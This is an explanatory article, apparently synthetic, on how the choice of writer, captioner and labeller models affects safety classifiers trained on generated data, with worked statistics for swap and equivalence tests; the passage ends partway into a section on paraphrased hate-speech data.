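# How the choice of generator models affects safety classifiers trained on synthetic data

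## What generator models do in safety training data

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a model that decides whether a prompt, response or image breaks a content policy, the written rules on what a service allows. It learns from labelled examples, many of which now come from other models, called generator models. A language model writes harmful requests, a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) describes pictures, and another model labels each item as safe or unsafe. The classifier trained on their output is called the student. Changing the generator may change the student, and experiments are needed to measure by how much.

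A guard usually sits just before or just after the main language model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard placed before the model. It classifies the user's prompt and returns a verdict and a policy category, and the surrounding application then blocks the prompt, lets it through, logs it or sends it to a human reviewer. Guards placed after the model check the response before the user receives it, which is why *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls guard models the last line of defence against a harmful output. Image guards such as Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) check both the images users upload and those models create.

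Prompts and responses need separate labels. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) assembled 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven open-weight models and found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. The models were fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so the share may differ for other models. But a label that fits the prompt will often be wrong for the whole exchange, so a developer has to decide before generating any data whether the student will judge prompts or exchanges.

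### Why human labels run short

Developers could avoid generators by collecting real examples and paying people to label them, but this is difficult for both images and text. For images, *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes manual moderation as expensive, impossible to scale and a risk to moderators' mental health, and adds that harmful images are hard to collect. For text, the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators agree only moderately on implicit toxicity, and that their psychological traits affect how many messages they mark as harmful.

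Careful labelling takes several people per item. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators label each example independently, and a model flags further cases for review. When the annotators disagree, a lead adjudicator and a second model propose resolutions, and three annotators who had no part in the dispute vote, so a contested example involves six people. By contrast, human reviewers for *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset with 1,503,284 training instances, checked 4,500 items, equal to about 0.3% of that number, and found 94.3% of them correct.

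Existing safety data lacks variety as well as volume. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness of small guard models to the narrow range of harmful instructions in that data. After 100,000 generated instructions were added, a clustering algorithm found 332 groups of similar prompts, up from 65. Any large addition would produce some of that increase, so the count alone is weak evidence of better coverage.

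Human labels can also go out of date when a policy changes. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. A company that rewrites its policy may therefore have to pay for new labels. *ShieldGemma 2* gives quick adaptation to a new policy as one reason to label with a model.

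### One text and one image through the pipeline

Lee and colleagues wanted a safety classifier small enough to run on a phone. They used Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to write requests, such as one for help forging a prescription. Two other language models answer each request, one with a refusal and one with a harmful reply, and a third copy of the request is paired with an empty response. Llama-Guard-3, an existing safety classifier, then assigns each of the three pairs a probability of harm and labels the pair harmful if the probability exceeds 0.5. The same request can therefore appear in the training data as harmful on its own and as safe when followed by a refusal.

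The student, DeBERTa-v3-large (435 million parameters), trains on these pairs and an existing training set, WildGuardMix. Half the weight in the training objective is for matching the output of the labeller, Llama-Guard-3, on every example, including the WildGuardMix examples that already had labels. Lee and colleagues then measure the student's accuracy against the human gold labels of four public benchmarks.

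*ShieldGemma 2* uses synthetic images to train a safety classifier. A generator combines entries from lists of topics, settings, regions and styles into a description, such as a pointillist painting of a man firing a rifle into a Marrakech market. Imagen, Google's image generator, turns the description into a picture. The labeller, Gemini 2 Flash, uses the written policy and a few solved cases to mark whether the picture violates the policy. The student, a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, learns to answer yes or no to the same question. Google made around 10,000 such images per policy. It tested the student on its own synthetic benchmark and on 603 images from UnsafeBench, a public dataset that it relabelled to fit its policies.

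That labelling doesn't use a captioner, but other systems turn the image into text first. *SIA* (2025), a method for making vision-language models answer more safely, captions the image so that every later step can work from text alone. If a training pipeline did the same with the Marrakech painting, the labeller would receive only the caption. If the caption were "a crowded market in Marrakech", it would leave out the rifle, and the label would probably be "safe". *SafeCap* (2026) describes how a caption that omits objects, visible text or context can leave the next model without the information it needs.

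Captions can affect which images enter a dataset even when the labeller judges the images themselves. To add real photographs, Google ran a text classifier over the captions of a large web collection, kept the images whose captions had a violation probability above 0.1 in at least one category, and randomly sampled 120,000 of them, so a violent photograph with a bland caption was unlikely to be selected.

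| Model | What it determines | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Topics, wording and difficulty of the examples | The policy, or the requests that real users will send |
| Captioner | Which visual details reach the later steps | The content of the image |
| Labeller | Which side of the policy line each example falls on | The range of examples it receives |
| Student | How the training data turn into verdicts on new items | The gaps and errors in that data |

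None of the four can change the gold labels as long as the developer keeps them away from the test set. If a model supplies the labels for its own test, the gold labels lose that protection.

### Whether the label or the example comes first

Pipelines differ in whether they choose the label or generate the text first. In a label-first design, the developer specifies a label and the generator writes an example to fit it. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses a single call to the generator to produce a harmful prompt and a benign twin, which shares its topic and much of its vocabulary but has a different intent. The twin of the prescription request might ask how pharmacists recognise forgeries. Because the sensitive words occur in both prompts, the classifier cannot use those words alone to predict the label. Of the 1,259,451 records in the finished dataset, 35% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless prompts close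 to the boundary, and the rest are ordinary requests. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) gives 74 open models risk definitions and has each generate pairs of risky and benign examples.

In such a design, label accuracy depends on the generator model, because each label is set before the text is written and is correct only if the model writes what the instruction asked for. If the harmful half comes out too mild, or the benign half contains usable instructions, the dataset gains a wrong label. *HaloGuard 1.0* guards against this with a second model that checks records against the specification and rewrites those that don't match. It also filters out refusals, after one in Swahili passed an English-language filter and entered the data as a harmless prompt.

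The other design starts with an example and then labels it. Xu and colleagues used a small classifier to pick candidates from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. Four vision-language models then checked each candidate against the definition of the harm category, and an image stayed in the dataset only if all four agreed that it fit. *GLiGuard* (2026) applies the idea to text on a smaller scale, using GPT-4.1 to label the unsafe examples in an existing dataset with the category of harm and the jailbreak strategy (the trick meant to get past a model's safeguards). Its main benchmarks for harmfulness do not depend on these labels.

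Many pipelines prompt a model to write unsafe text and then label the output in a separate step. *HarmAug* prompts a model to write something harmful, but Llama-Guard-3 assigns the final label. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a language model rewrites harmless captions into unsafe ones, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then labels each generated caption from scratch. Two image classifiers label the matching image separately, so a caption and its image can have different labels.

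When labelling comes last, a developer can isolate the labeller's effect by replacing the labeller and keeping every example's text the same. In a pure label-first pipeline, replacing the writer changes both the text and the labels, so either could cause a change in the student's accuracy.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts. By the gold labels 100 of them are unsafe, and the student flags 120.

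| Gold label | Student flags the prompt | Student lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe: 80 / 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the student flags: 80 / 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73,

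and it sits closer to the lower value than an ordinary average would. Plain accuracy looks far better at 94%, but a classifier that never flags anything would score 90% on this test, which makes accuracy a poor guide when unsafe prompts are rare. The false-positive rate can mislead as well. The student wrongly flags only 4.4% of the safe prompts, and those 40 prompts make up a third of everything it blocks.

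A classifier can easily get high recall by flagging most images. On Google's test for violent images, where 32% of the images break the policy, GPT-4o mini had 100% recall but only 40.2% precision, so it must have flagged about four fifths of the set. *ShieldGemma 2* had 90.4% recall and 80.3% precision, and its F1 was 85.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-4o mini.

All these figures are for one decision threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. In the worked example, raising the threshold until the student flags only 60 prompts, 54 of them unsafe, increases precision to 0.90 but lowers recall to 0.54 and F1 to 0.68, without any change to the model. AUPRC avoids this dependence on a single threshold by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, while random scores would give about 0.10 here, the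 share of unsafe prompts in the test.

F1 and AUPRC can lead to different conclusions. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, Llama-Guard-1 and Llama-Guard-3 have nearly equal average AUPRC (0.768 and 0.772) but very different F1 (0.579 and 0.708). Llama-Guard-1 ranks prompts about as well overall, but its threshold suits these benchmarks poorly. In the same study, the generated data raised the student's average AUPRC from 0.796 to 0.836 but its F1 only from 0.727 to 0.736, so a reader looking only at F1 would conclude that the data had little effect.

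Both measures also depend on the test set. For sexual content, *ShieldGemma 2* had an F1 of 88.6% on Google's synthetic benchmark and 64.2% on the relabelled UnsafeBench images. Relabelling left fewer violations to find, which tends to lower precision, but the synthetic benchmark also came from Google's own data pipeline and probably resembled the training images. A respectable F1 can also occur alongside weak agreement with human judges. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) reports a class-averaged F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 for two automatic judges. Their Cohen's kappa with human judges, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.20 to 0.30, or 0.45 to 0.55 when the judges had reference answers.

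### Which differences reach the student

The models available for these roles differ in price, licence, size, how often they refuse and what they classify as harmful. The writer model in *HarmAug* has 2 billion parameters, while the model that writes the reasoning annotations for text, images and video in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) has 397 billion. Price and licence affect the student only by ruling some models out.

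Kath and colleagues describe leading models that refuse to write certain kinds of abuse and others that readily produce highly toxic text, so the choice of generator can determine which harms the classifier sees in training. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, a second model annotates the samples that the first rejects under its safety policy. This fills the gap, but the labels for those samples then come from a different model than the rest. The choice of labelling model affects the data even more directly, since some models mark too much as abusive and others too little.

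It is less clear whether such traces change the student's accuracy on gold labels. The student usually learns from older data as well, which may cover a topic that one writer avoided, and a labeller's errors may be too few or too scattered to shift the student's decision boundary. Where differences between generators do not affect the student, the builder can use the cheapest model whose licence permits the use.

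## How to test whether the choice of generator matters

A developer can run a swap test to find out whether a cheaper generator would be good enough. The developer replaces one generator with another, keeps the rest of the pipeline the same, retrains the student and compares accuracy. The student's generator dependence is how much its accuracy varies across the generators. *RoSE* (2025), which proposes a way to choose generators without human test data, reports that there is no established framework for choosing a generator to train a downstream classifier, so developers have to borrow one from other tasks.

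*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful test design. It compared six language models as sources of training data for mathematics, coding and instruction following. Within each setting, every model received the same prompt template and seed examples and produced 10,000 training items. Kim and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and tested the copies on the same benchmarks.

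### The procedure

For a safety classifier, the steps would be:

1. Fix the prompt template, the number of training examples, the share of unsafe examples in each policy category, the student and its training settings, and a test set with gold labels.
2. Change one generator. In the pipeline of Lee and colleagues, a writer swap would replace Gemma-1.1-2b-it and keep Llama-Guard-3 as the labeller.
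3. Generate the data and train the student several times for each generator, with a different random seed each time. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the student's initial weights.
4. Score every student on the gold labels, set its decision threshold by the same rule, and save its verdict on each test item.
5. Report the mean score for each generator, the spread across seeds, the range from the best generator to the worst, and the score in the worst policy category.

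A shared template can still favor one generator. If the developer wrote it while working with one model, it probably suits that model, and a rival might do better with different wording. Similarly, training settings tuned on the old generator's data put the new generator at a disadvantage. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the search for good settings, such as the learning rate, added about as much variation to the results as the random initial weights did. The developer can tune separately for each generator with the same number of trials, or use the student's default settings throughout, which takes less computation.

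How much the generator appears to matter can depend on the metric. *MisSynth* (2025) used four OpenAI models in turn to write training data for a classifier of logical fallacies. Accuracy ranged from 0.731 to 0.764. Macro F1, which averages the F1 of each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones, ranged from 0.621 to 0.705. The comparison reports only one score per generator on each metric and no variation across seeds, so part of either range may be due to chance.

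Differences between categories can cancel out in an average, which is why it helps to report the result for the worst category. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) re-examined two methods of training an image model to detect unfamiliar pictures. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture above a familiar one. Averaged over five test sets, the methods differed by only 0.006, but the newer method was 0.028 better on one set and 0.012 worse on another. Changing the generator could similarly improve a safety classifier's detection of hate speech and weaken its detection of self-harm, with little change in the average.

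### Refusals and filters change the amount of data

Step 1 calls for equal amounts of data, but generators given the same number of requests rarely return the same number of usable examples. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, needed toxic prompts as raw material and used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with fewer restrictions, because safety-aligned models such as GPT-4 would not write them. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) used nine open models to rewrite toxic comments in neutral language, removed refusals with a classifier, and kept the highest-ranked of the remaining rewrites. The number of accepted rewrites varied by model and language, and Qwen 2.5 contributed the most.

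Suppose two generators each receive 10,000 requests. Generator A refuses 5% of them, and a quality filter removes 10% of the rest, leaving 8,550 examples. Generator B refuses 40%, and the filter removes 20% of the rest, leaving 4,800. If the classifier trained on generator B's data scores lower, the cause could be worse examples or fewer of them.

The developer can cut both datasets to 4,800 examples to compare the examples themselves, or use both datasets in full to compare what 10,000 requests to each generator yield. The second comparison may matter more to someone with a fixed budget. Both are legitimate, but readers can't tell which one a score comes from unless the developer also reports the number of requests, refusals, filtered examples and examples used in training.

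Researchers need to record these counts separately for each policy category. A generator that refuses every request about weapons can still reach 4,800 examples by writing more about fraud, but the classifier trained on its output will learn nothing about weapons from the generated data. Filling the missing category with another model's examples would hide the problem, because the test would no longer compare single generators.

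In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a model judge detected refusals better than keyword matching did. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct twice whether each output was a refusal, discarded the output if either answer was yes, and published a refusal rate for every model.

Duplicates also reduce the yield. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a filter that removes near-copies within the generated set, then examples that closely repeat the human-written reference data. Such a filter removes more of the output of a repetitive generator than of a varied one. Kim and colleagues left their data unfiltered to measure the generators' raw ability. A developer who will filter in production should apply the same filter in the test, since filtering may remove much of the difference between two generators.

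### Variation between runs

Two students trained on data from the same generator will score differently. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this kind of variation on five tasks by changing one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. Resampling the data caused the most variation, while the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. In their simulations, comparing one run with another found an improvement in about 10% of cases where none existed and missed about 75% of improvements large enough to matter.

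In a swap test the generated dataset is itself a random draw, because the same writer will produce different examples if prompted again. If a developer generates the data once and retrains the student ten times, all ten students share whatever was lucky or unlucky about that dataset. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average over *k* runs that are correlated in this way:

Var = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

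Here V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With ten independent runs, ρ is zero and the variance of the average falls to 0.10 V. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 0.55 V, and more retraining runs cannot bring it below 0.5 V. The developer therefore needs to generate new data for each run, or at least draw a different sample from a larger generated pool. Knopov and Shvai state the general requirement that a run include every random stage that the compared methods would repeat.

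The size of the variation is hard to guess in advance. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from scratch with the same recipe but a different seed, then adapted to several classification tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.002 on one task, 0.005 on another and 0.061 on a third. A two-point gap in accuracy between generators would be convincing on the first task, but on the third it could easily come from the choice of seed.

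In a same-generator control, the developer makes two sets of runs with one generator and compares them as if they came from different generators. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind on two samples from one model. If the control produces a gap of 2 F1 points, a 2-point gap between generators is weak evidence that the choice of generator matters.

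The gap between the best and worst mean scores needs particular caution because it grows with the number of generators, even when they are all equally good. If the mean scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 1.1 standard deviations for two generators and 2.5 for six.

### Sampling error on the test set

The test set adds uncertainty of its own, because another 1,000 prompts would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. For a student with accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is

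SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 85% measured on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000) = 0.0113, or about 1.1 points. The squared standard errors of two independent estimates add up, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the scores must differ by about 3 points before the developer can tell them apart.

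But the students in a swap test judge the same items, and most items are easy or hard for both. Miller recommends taking the difference on each item and calculating the standard error from those differences. Suppose one student gets 850 of the 1,000 items right and the other 830, with these invented counts:

| | Student B right | Student B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student A right | 795 | 55 |
| Student A wrong | 35 | 115 |

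Only the 90 items on which exactly one student is right contribute to the difference of 2 points. With *b* = 55 and *c* = 35, the paired standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(90 − 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.0095

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points and just excludes zero. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval from −1.2 to 5.2. The gain costs nothing except storage, but the developer has to keep each student's verdicts with matching item identifiers. The experimenters behind *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had kept the outcome of each item but had not linked them across conditions, and could not run paired tests afterwards.

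Related test items provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A safety benchmark may include the same request in eight languages or wrapped in a dozen jailbreaks, and a student that misses one version will often miss the others. Miller calculated standard errors that account for such groups. On one reading-comprehension test, with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large as it would be if the questions were treated as independent.

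Recall is less certain than accuracy because it depends only on the unsafe items. In the earlier example, with 100 unsafe prompts out of 1,000, the recall of 0.80 has a standard error of 4 points. For a policy category with 25 unsafe prompts and the same recall, the standard error is 8 points, so the worst of ten such categories will look bad partly by chance. The standard error of F1 has no comparably simple formula, but the developer can estimate it by resampling the test set at random, with replacement, many times and recalculating F1 for each resampled set.

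All of this compares two particular students, which is a narrower matter than comparing two generators. Knopov and Shvai simulated what happens when researchers redraw the test items but ignore the variation between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, their supposed 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not help. To compare generators, the developer should treat each run's score as one observation and calculate

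SE = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where *s* is the standard deviation across a generator's runs and *n* now counts the runs. When every run uses the same test set, this is the whole error for a conclusion about that test set. Whether the conclusion holds for another benchmark is a separate matter that extra runs can't settle.

### Showing that dependence is small

Developers will often hope that the choice of generator makes no difference, but a non-significant result doesn't establish that. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that such a result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the experiment was too small or noisy to detect one. A swap test with two runs per generator will rarely give a significant result for a difference of any plausible size.

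An equivalence test assumes that the choice of generator makes a difference large enough to matter unless the data rule this out. The developer decides in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that, at the usual 5% level, the generators count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between these two limits.

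In two invented swap tests, each generator has five runs, the average F1 difference is 0.003 and the equivalence margin is 0.01. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.005, the 90% interval runs from −0.003 to 0.009, which is within the margin, so the developer can call the generators equivalent. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the interval runs from −0.021 to 0.027. The difference is not statistically significant in either test, but in the noisier one the new generator could still be two points worse.

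A difference can also be real but too small to matter. When Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on one of the BERT tasks, accuracy differed by 0.004, with a 90% interval from 0.0028 to 0.0052. The whole interval is clearly above zero and well within a margin of 0.01.

The margin should depend on the decision at stake. If a service receives 10,000 unsafe prompts a day, each percentage point of recall lost lets another 100 through, and the developer has to decide how many more missed prompts to accept for the saving on the generator. Lakens suggests that researchers without such a basis use the smallest effect their experiment has enough power to examine. This seems a poor choice for a safety classifier, because smaller experiments would then be held to a more lenient standard.

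The developer also has to set the margin before seeing the results. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two medical image classifiers, set a margin of 3 percentage points before the cross-validation. It also reported the smallest margin at which the classifiers would have passed, so that readers could apply a stricter one. Calculating only that smallest margin afterwards gives a weaker result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins derived from the data "exclusion bounds", which rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence.

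A developer who wants to replace an expensive generator with a cheap one may only need to rule out a loss in classifier performance larger than the margin, since an improvement would be welcome.

Equivalence takes more runs than most published comparisons have. For a true difference of zero, an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% error level, the formula in Knopov and Shvai reduces to roughly

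n ≈ 17 × (s/δ)²

runs per generator, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the margin. They advise at least five runs whatever the formula gives. In their image-model example *s* was 0.008, which meant 12 runs per method for a margin of 0.01 and 45 for a margin of 0.005, after a correction for small samples. The original comparison had two runs per method and, by their estimate, about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. If the true difference was the 0.006 that the original comparison observed, even a margin of 0.01 would take about 42 runs.

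The developer won't know *s* in advance. Knopov and Shvai suggest a pilot of four to six runs per method, but in their trials a five-run pilot often underestimated the variation, and the full experiments succeeded only 60 to 66% of the time. Using a cautious upper estimate of *s* raised this to 78 to 80% but required about 50% more runs. Training a student of a few hundred million parameters is probably affordable, but the cost of generating new data for every run may limit the number of runs more.

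### When two generators interact

Even a well-run swap test measures the effect of one generator with the others as they are. In the following invented example, a developer tries two captioners with two labellers and measures the student's F1:

| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner A | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Captioner B | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Captioner A with labeller 1 scores 0.84. Replacing only the labeller lowers the score by 0.04, and replacing only the captioner lowers it by 0.01. If these losses added up, captioner B with labeller 2 would score 0.79, but it scores 0.70, which is 0.09 lower. A developer who had tested only the two single swaps would have concluded that the captioner hardly matters and might have chosen captioner B with labeller 2, the worst of the four combinations.

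This could happen if captioner B often leaves out details like the rifle in the Marrakech painting. Labeller 1 might still label many of these captions correctly because it marks vague captions of tense scenes as unsafe, while labeller 2 might mark a caption unsafe only if it names something forbidden. Captioner B's omissions would then do much more damage with labeller 2 than with labeller 1.

Kim and colleagues found an interaction between the generator and the kind of work it did. They measured how much of the performance gap between the untrained student and Meta's own instruction-tuned version each dataset closed. When the generators wrote new problems, GPT-4o's data closed 46.8% of the gap on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's closed 24.1%. When they improved existing examples, the order reversed, with 6.7% for GPT-4o and 17.9% for Claude. The generator's effect can also depend on the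 classification task. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), simple classifiers trained on data from GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 had almost equal accuracy on a Twitter dataset (0.50 and 0.51) but not on a dataset of user intents (0.53 and 0.40). Changing the generator may therefore matter for a fraud classifier even if it makes little difference to a hate speech classifier.

The number of training runs grows quickly when every combination is tested. At five runs per combination, two captioners and two labellers require 20 trained students, while three writers, three captioners and three labellers require 135. Interactions are also harder to measure than single swaps, because the estimate combines four averages instead of two and needs twice as many runs per combination for the same precision. With a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs and five runs per combination, the standard error of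 the interaction is about 0.009, so the interaction of 0.09 in the example would be unmistakable, but one of 0.01 could be noise. A developer who can't test every combination can use single swaps to discard poor candidates, then compare the exact combination intended for release with the existing pipeline. That comparison will include any interaction between the generators, but it won't identify which one caused a loss.

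## Choosing the model that writes the examples

The writer composes the requests, posts or conversations that the student learns from. For a safety classifier, much of that text has to be harmful, and language models trained for safety often refuse to write it. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemma-1.1-2b-it for harmful instructions with a plain prompt, it produced one in only 13% of 10,000 attempts. Refusals rule out some models and make others expensive to use, so a developer may have to consider a small or lightly safeguarded writer instead of the most capable one available. How much this lowers accuracy depends on the benchmark and on whether the writer also determines the labels.

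### Six writers for one guard model

*HarmAug* compares six open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, as writers of training examples for a guard model. Lee and colleagues gave each writer the same prompt template, used Llama-Guard-3 to label all the results, and trained DeBERTa-v3-large three times on each writer's data. Four writers were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. The fifth was the base version of Llama-3.1, which only continues text, and the sixth was a copy of Llama-2 fine-tuned on 100 adversarial prompts.

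The study also trained some students without added data and others with Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which makes new examples without a language model by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words in existing ones. In the table, the figure after each ± is the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Source of the added data | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
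| None | 0.7274 ± 0.0062 | 0.7962 ± 0.0060 | 0.6837 ± 0.0170 |
| EDA | 0.7133 ± 0.0119 | 0.8161 ± 0.0004 | 0.7141 ± 0.0123 |
| Llama-3.1 base (8B) | 0.7348 ± 0.0076 | 0.8122 ± 0.0016 | 0.6588 ± 0.0154 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct (8B) | 0.7345 ± 0.0054 | 0.8194 ± 0.0059 | 0.7141 ± 0.0263 |
| Mistral-0.3 Instruct (7B) | 0.7342 ± 0.0157 | 0.8207 ± 0.0033 | 0.7075 ± 0.0054 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2 (7B) | 0.7386 ± 0.0039 | 0.8213 ± 0.0010 | 0.7052 ± 0.0042 |
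| Phi-3.5 Instruct (3.8B) | 0.7295 ± 0.0113 | 0.8223 ± 0.0030 | 0.7180 ± 0.0090 |
| Gemma-1.1 Instruct (2B) | 0.7357 ± 0.0076 | 0.8362 ± 0.0056 | 0.7553 ± 0.0101 |

Adding data from any of the generators raised both of the student's averages, and the smallest generator produced the best AUPRC. These results alone don't show that the choice of generator hardly matters or that a cheap one is good enough.

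The F1 scores are compatible with that conclusion but can't establish it. The best and worst writers are 0.009 apart, and with this much variation between runs, the best and worst of six equally good writers would be about 0.014 apart on average. But the 0.009 range is larger than the average benefit of adding the generated data, which raised F1 by only 0.007. The experiment can barely detect that benefit, so it will not detect differences between writers. Even Gemma and Llama-3.1 Instruct, whose F1 scores differ by 0.001, would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01, because the 90% interval for their difference runs from about −0.011 to 0.013. The formula from Knopov and Shvai suggests that a test with that margin needs about 15 runs per writer, and this study had three.

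AUPRC differs between generator models by more than chance alone would produce. The observed range is 0.024, compared with about 0.006 expected by chance, and is nearly as large as the average gain of 0.026 from adding generated data. Much of this range is due to Gemma. Without it, the range falls to 0.010, which is still about twice what chance would produce among five generators.

Gemma may have had an advantage, though. Lee and colleagues chose hard labels over several ways of softening the labeller's output because hard labels gave the best average AUPRC in the main experiments, where Gemma was the writer. That choice may suit Gemma's data best. There is also little reason to think that smaller writers are better in general. The same study tested GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, after training it to write prompts that Llama-Guard-3 scores as harmful, and the student reached an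 average AUPRC of only 0.805. GPT-2's training differed from the treatment of the other six writers, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

Lee and colleagues write that generated data beat the other augmentation methods on average, whichever model wrote it. This is true of F1 but not of AUPRC, where the base version of Llama-3.1 (0.8122) fell below EDA (0.8161), a method that shuffles and replaces words. Four of the other models beat EDA by only 0.003 to 0.006. A developer who had picked any model except Gemma would have gained little in AUPRC over EDA, although the F1 comparison favors the language models more.

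### Differences that the average hides

The choice of generator mattered most on ToxicChat, one of the two benchmarks that contain prompts without responses. AUPRC ranged from 0.659 to 0.755, a range four times as wide as that of the average across benchmarks. With data from the base version of Llama-3.1, the student scored lower than with no added data on both AUPRC (0.659 against 0.684) and F1 (0.586 against 0.612). Each score comes from three runs, so this drop could be due to chance. The gap between base Llama-3.1 and Gemma is about nine times its standard error, which is too large for chance to explain.

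On the two benchmarks that pair prompts with responses, adding synthetic examples barely changed the student's score, whichever model wrote them. On HarmBench, the student had an AUPRC of 0.881 without added data and between 0.877 and 0.884 with examples from the six writer models. On the test split of WildGuardMix, it had 0.834 without added data and between 0.826 and 0.838 with it. Averaging these benchmarks with ToxicChat understates how much the choice of writer matters for a guard that screens prompts. About two thirds of Gemma's lead over the runner-up comes from ToxicChat.

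The ranking of the generators also changes between benchmarks. The base version of Llama-3.1 ranked last of the six on ToxicChat but had the highest F1 and AUPRC on WildGuardMix. The student's original training data also came from WildGuardMix, so a developer who tested only on held-out examples from that dataset would have chosen the generator that did worst on ToxicChat.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, which also contains only prompts, the student trained on Gemma's examples had the highest AUPRC of the six (0.879) but the second-lowest F1 (0.724), which suggests that its threshold was poorly placed. A developer who sets the threshold on separate validation data might get a better classifier from Gemma's examples than the F1 scores suggest.

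### How the rest of the pipeline limits the writer

In *HarmAug*, Llama-Guard-3 labels the generator's output, so many of the generator's failures don't become wrong labels. For example, one instruction that Gemma generated as harmful was to write a story about the moral implications of hyper-realistic avatars. Llama-Guard-3 gave it a harm score of 0.002, so the prompt on its own entered the data as a safe example.

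Suppose a writer softens 2,000 of 10,000 requests until they no longer break the policy. In a label-first pipeline without further checks, the student learns from 2,000 false labels. With a separate and accurate labeller, it learns from 8,000 harmful examples and 2,000 safe ones, which might help if the safe ones are close to the boundary. The fixed labeller also passes the same mistakes to all six students. If it wrongly labels a certain kind of fraud as safe, every student learns to do the same, and a comparison between writers won't reveal the problem.

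The six writer models also had limited control over the training data. Each prompt contained example requests drawn at random from WildGuardMix, which pulled all six towards the same style and topics, and other models wrote the replies. Every run also used the same WildGuardMix training data, which alone gave the student an average F1 of 0.727.

Other changes to the same pipeline made a larger difference than the choice of generator. When Lee and colleagues removed the copies of each request that have an empty response, average AUPRC fell from 0.836 to 0.763, a loss three times the range between generators. When they kept Gemma's data and changed the student model, average AUPRC ranged from 0.706 for Qwen2-Instruct to 0.836 for DeBERTa-v3-large among four students with 335 to 494 million parameters. A developer with time for only one experiment would probably learn more by varying the student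 or the mix of prompts and exchanges than by varying the generator.

### Rewriting existing posts

Studies of hate speech detection, a narrower task than general safety classification, show what happens without a separate labeller. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2 Chat 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct to paraphrase 30,132 posts from Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus of human-labelled posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. They chose paraphrasing partly because models that refuse to write hateful messages from scratch may still reword existing ones. Each paraphrase kept the label of its original. The classifier was RoBERTa Large, with five runs per condition.

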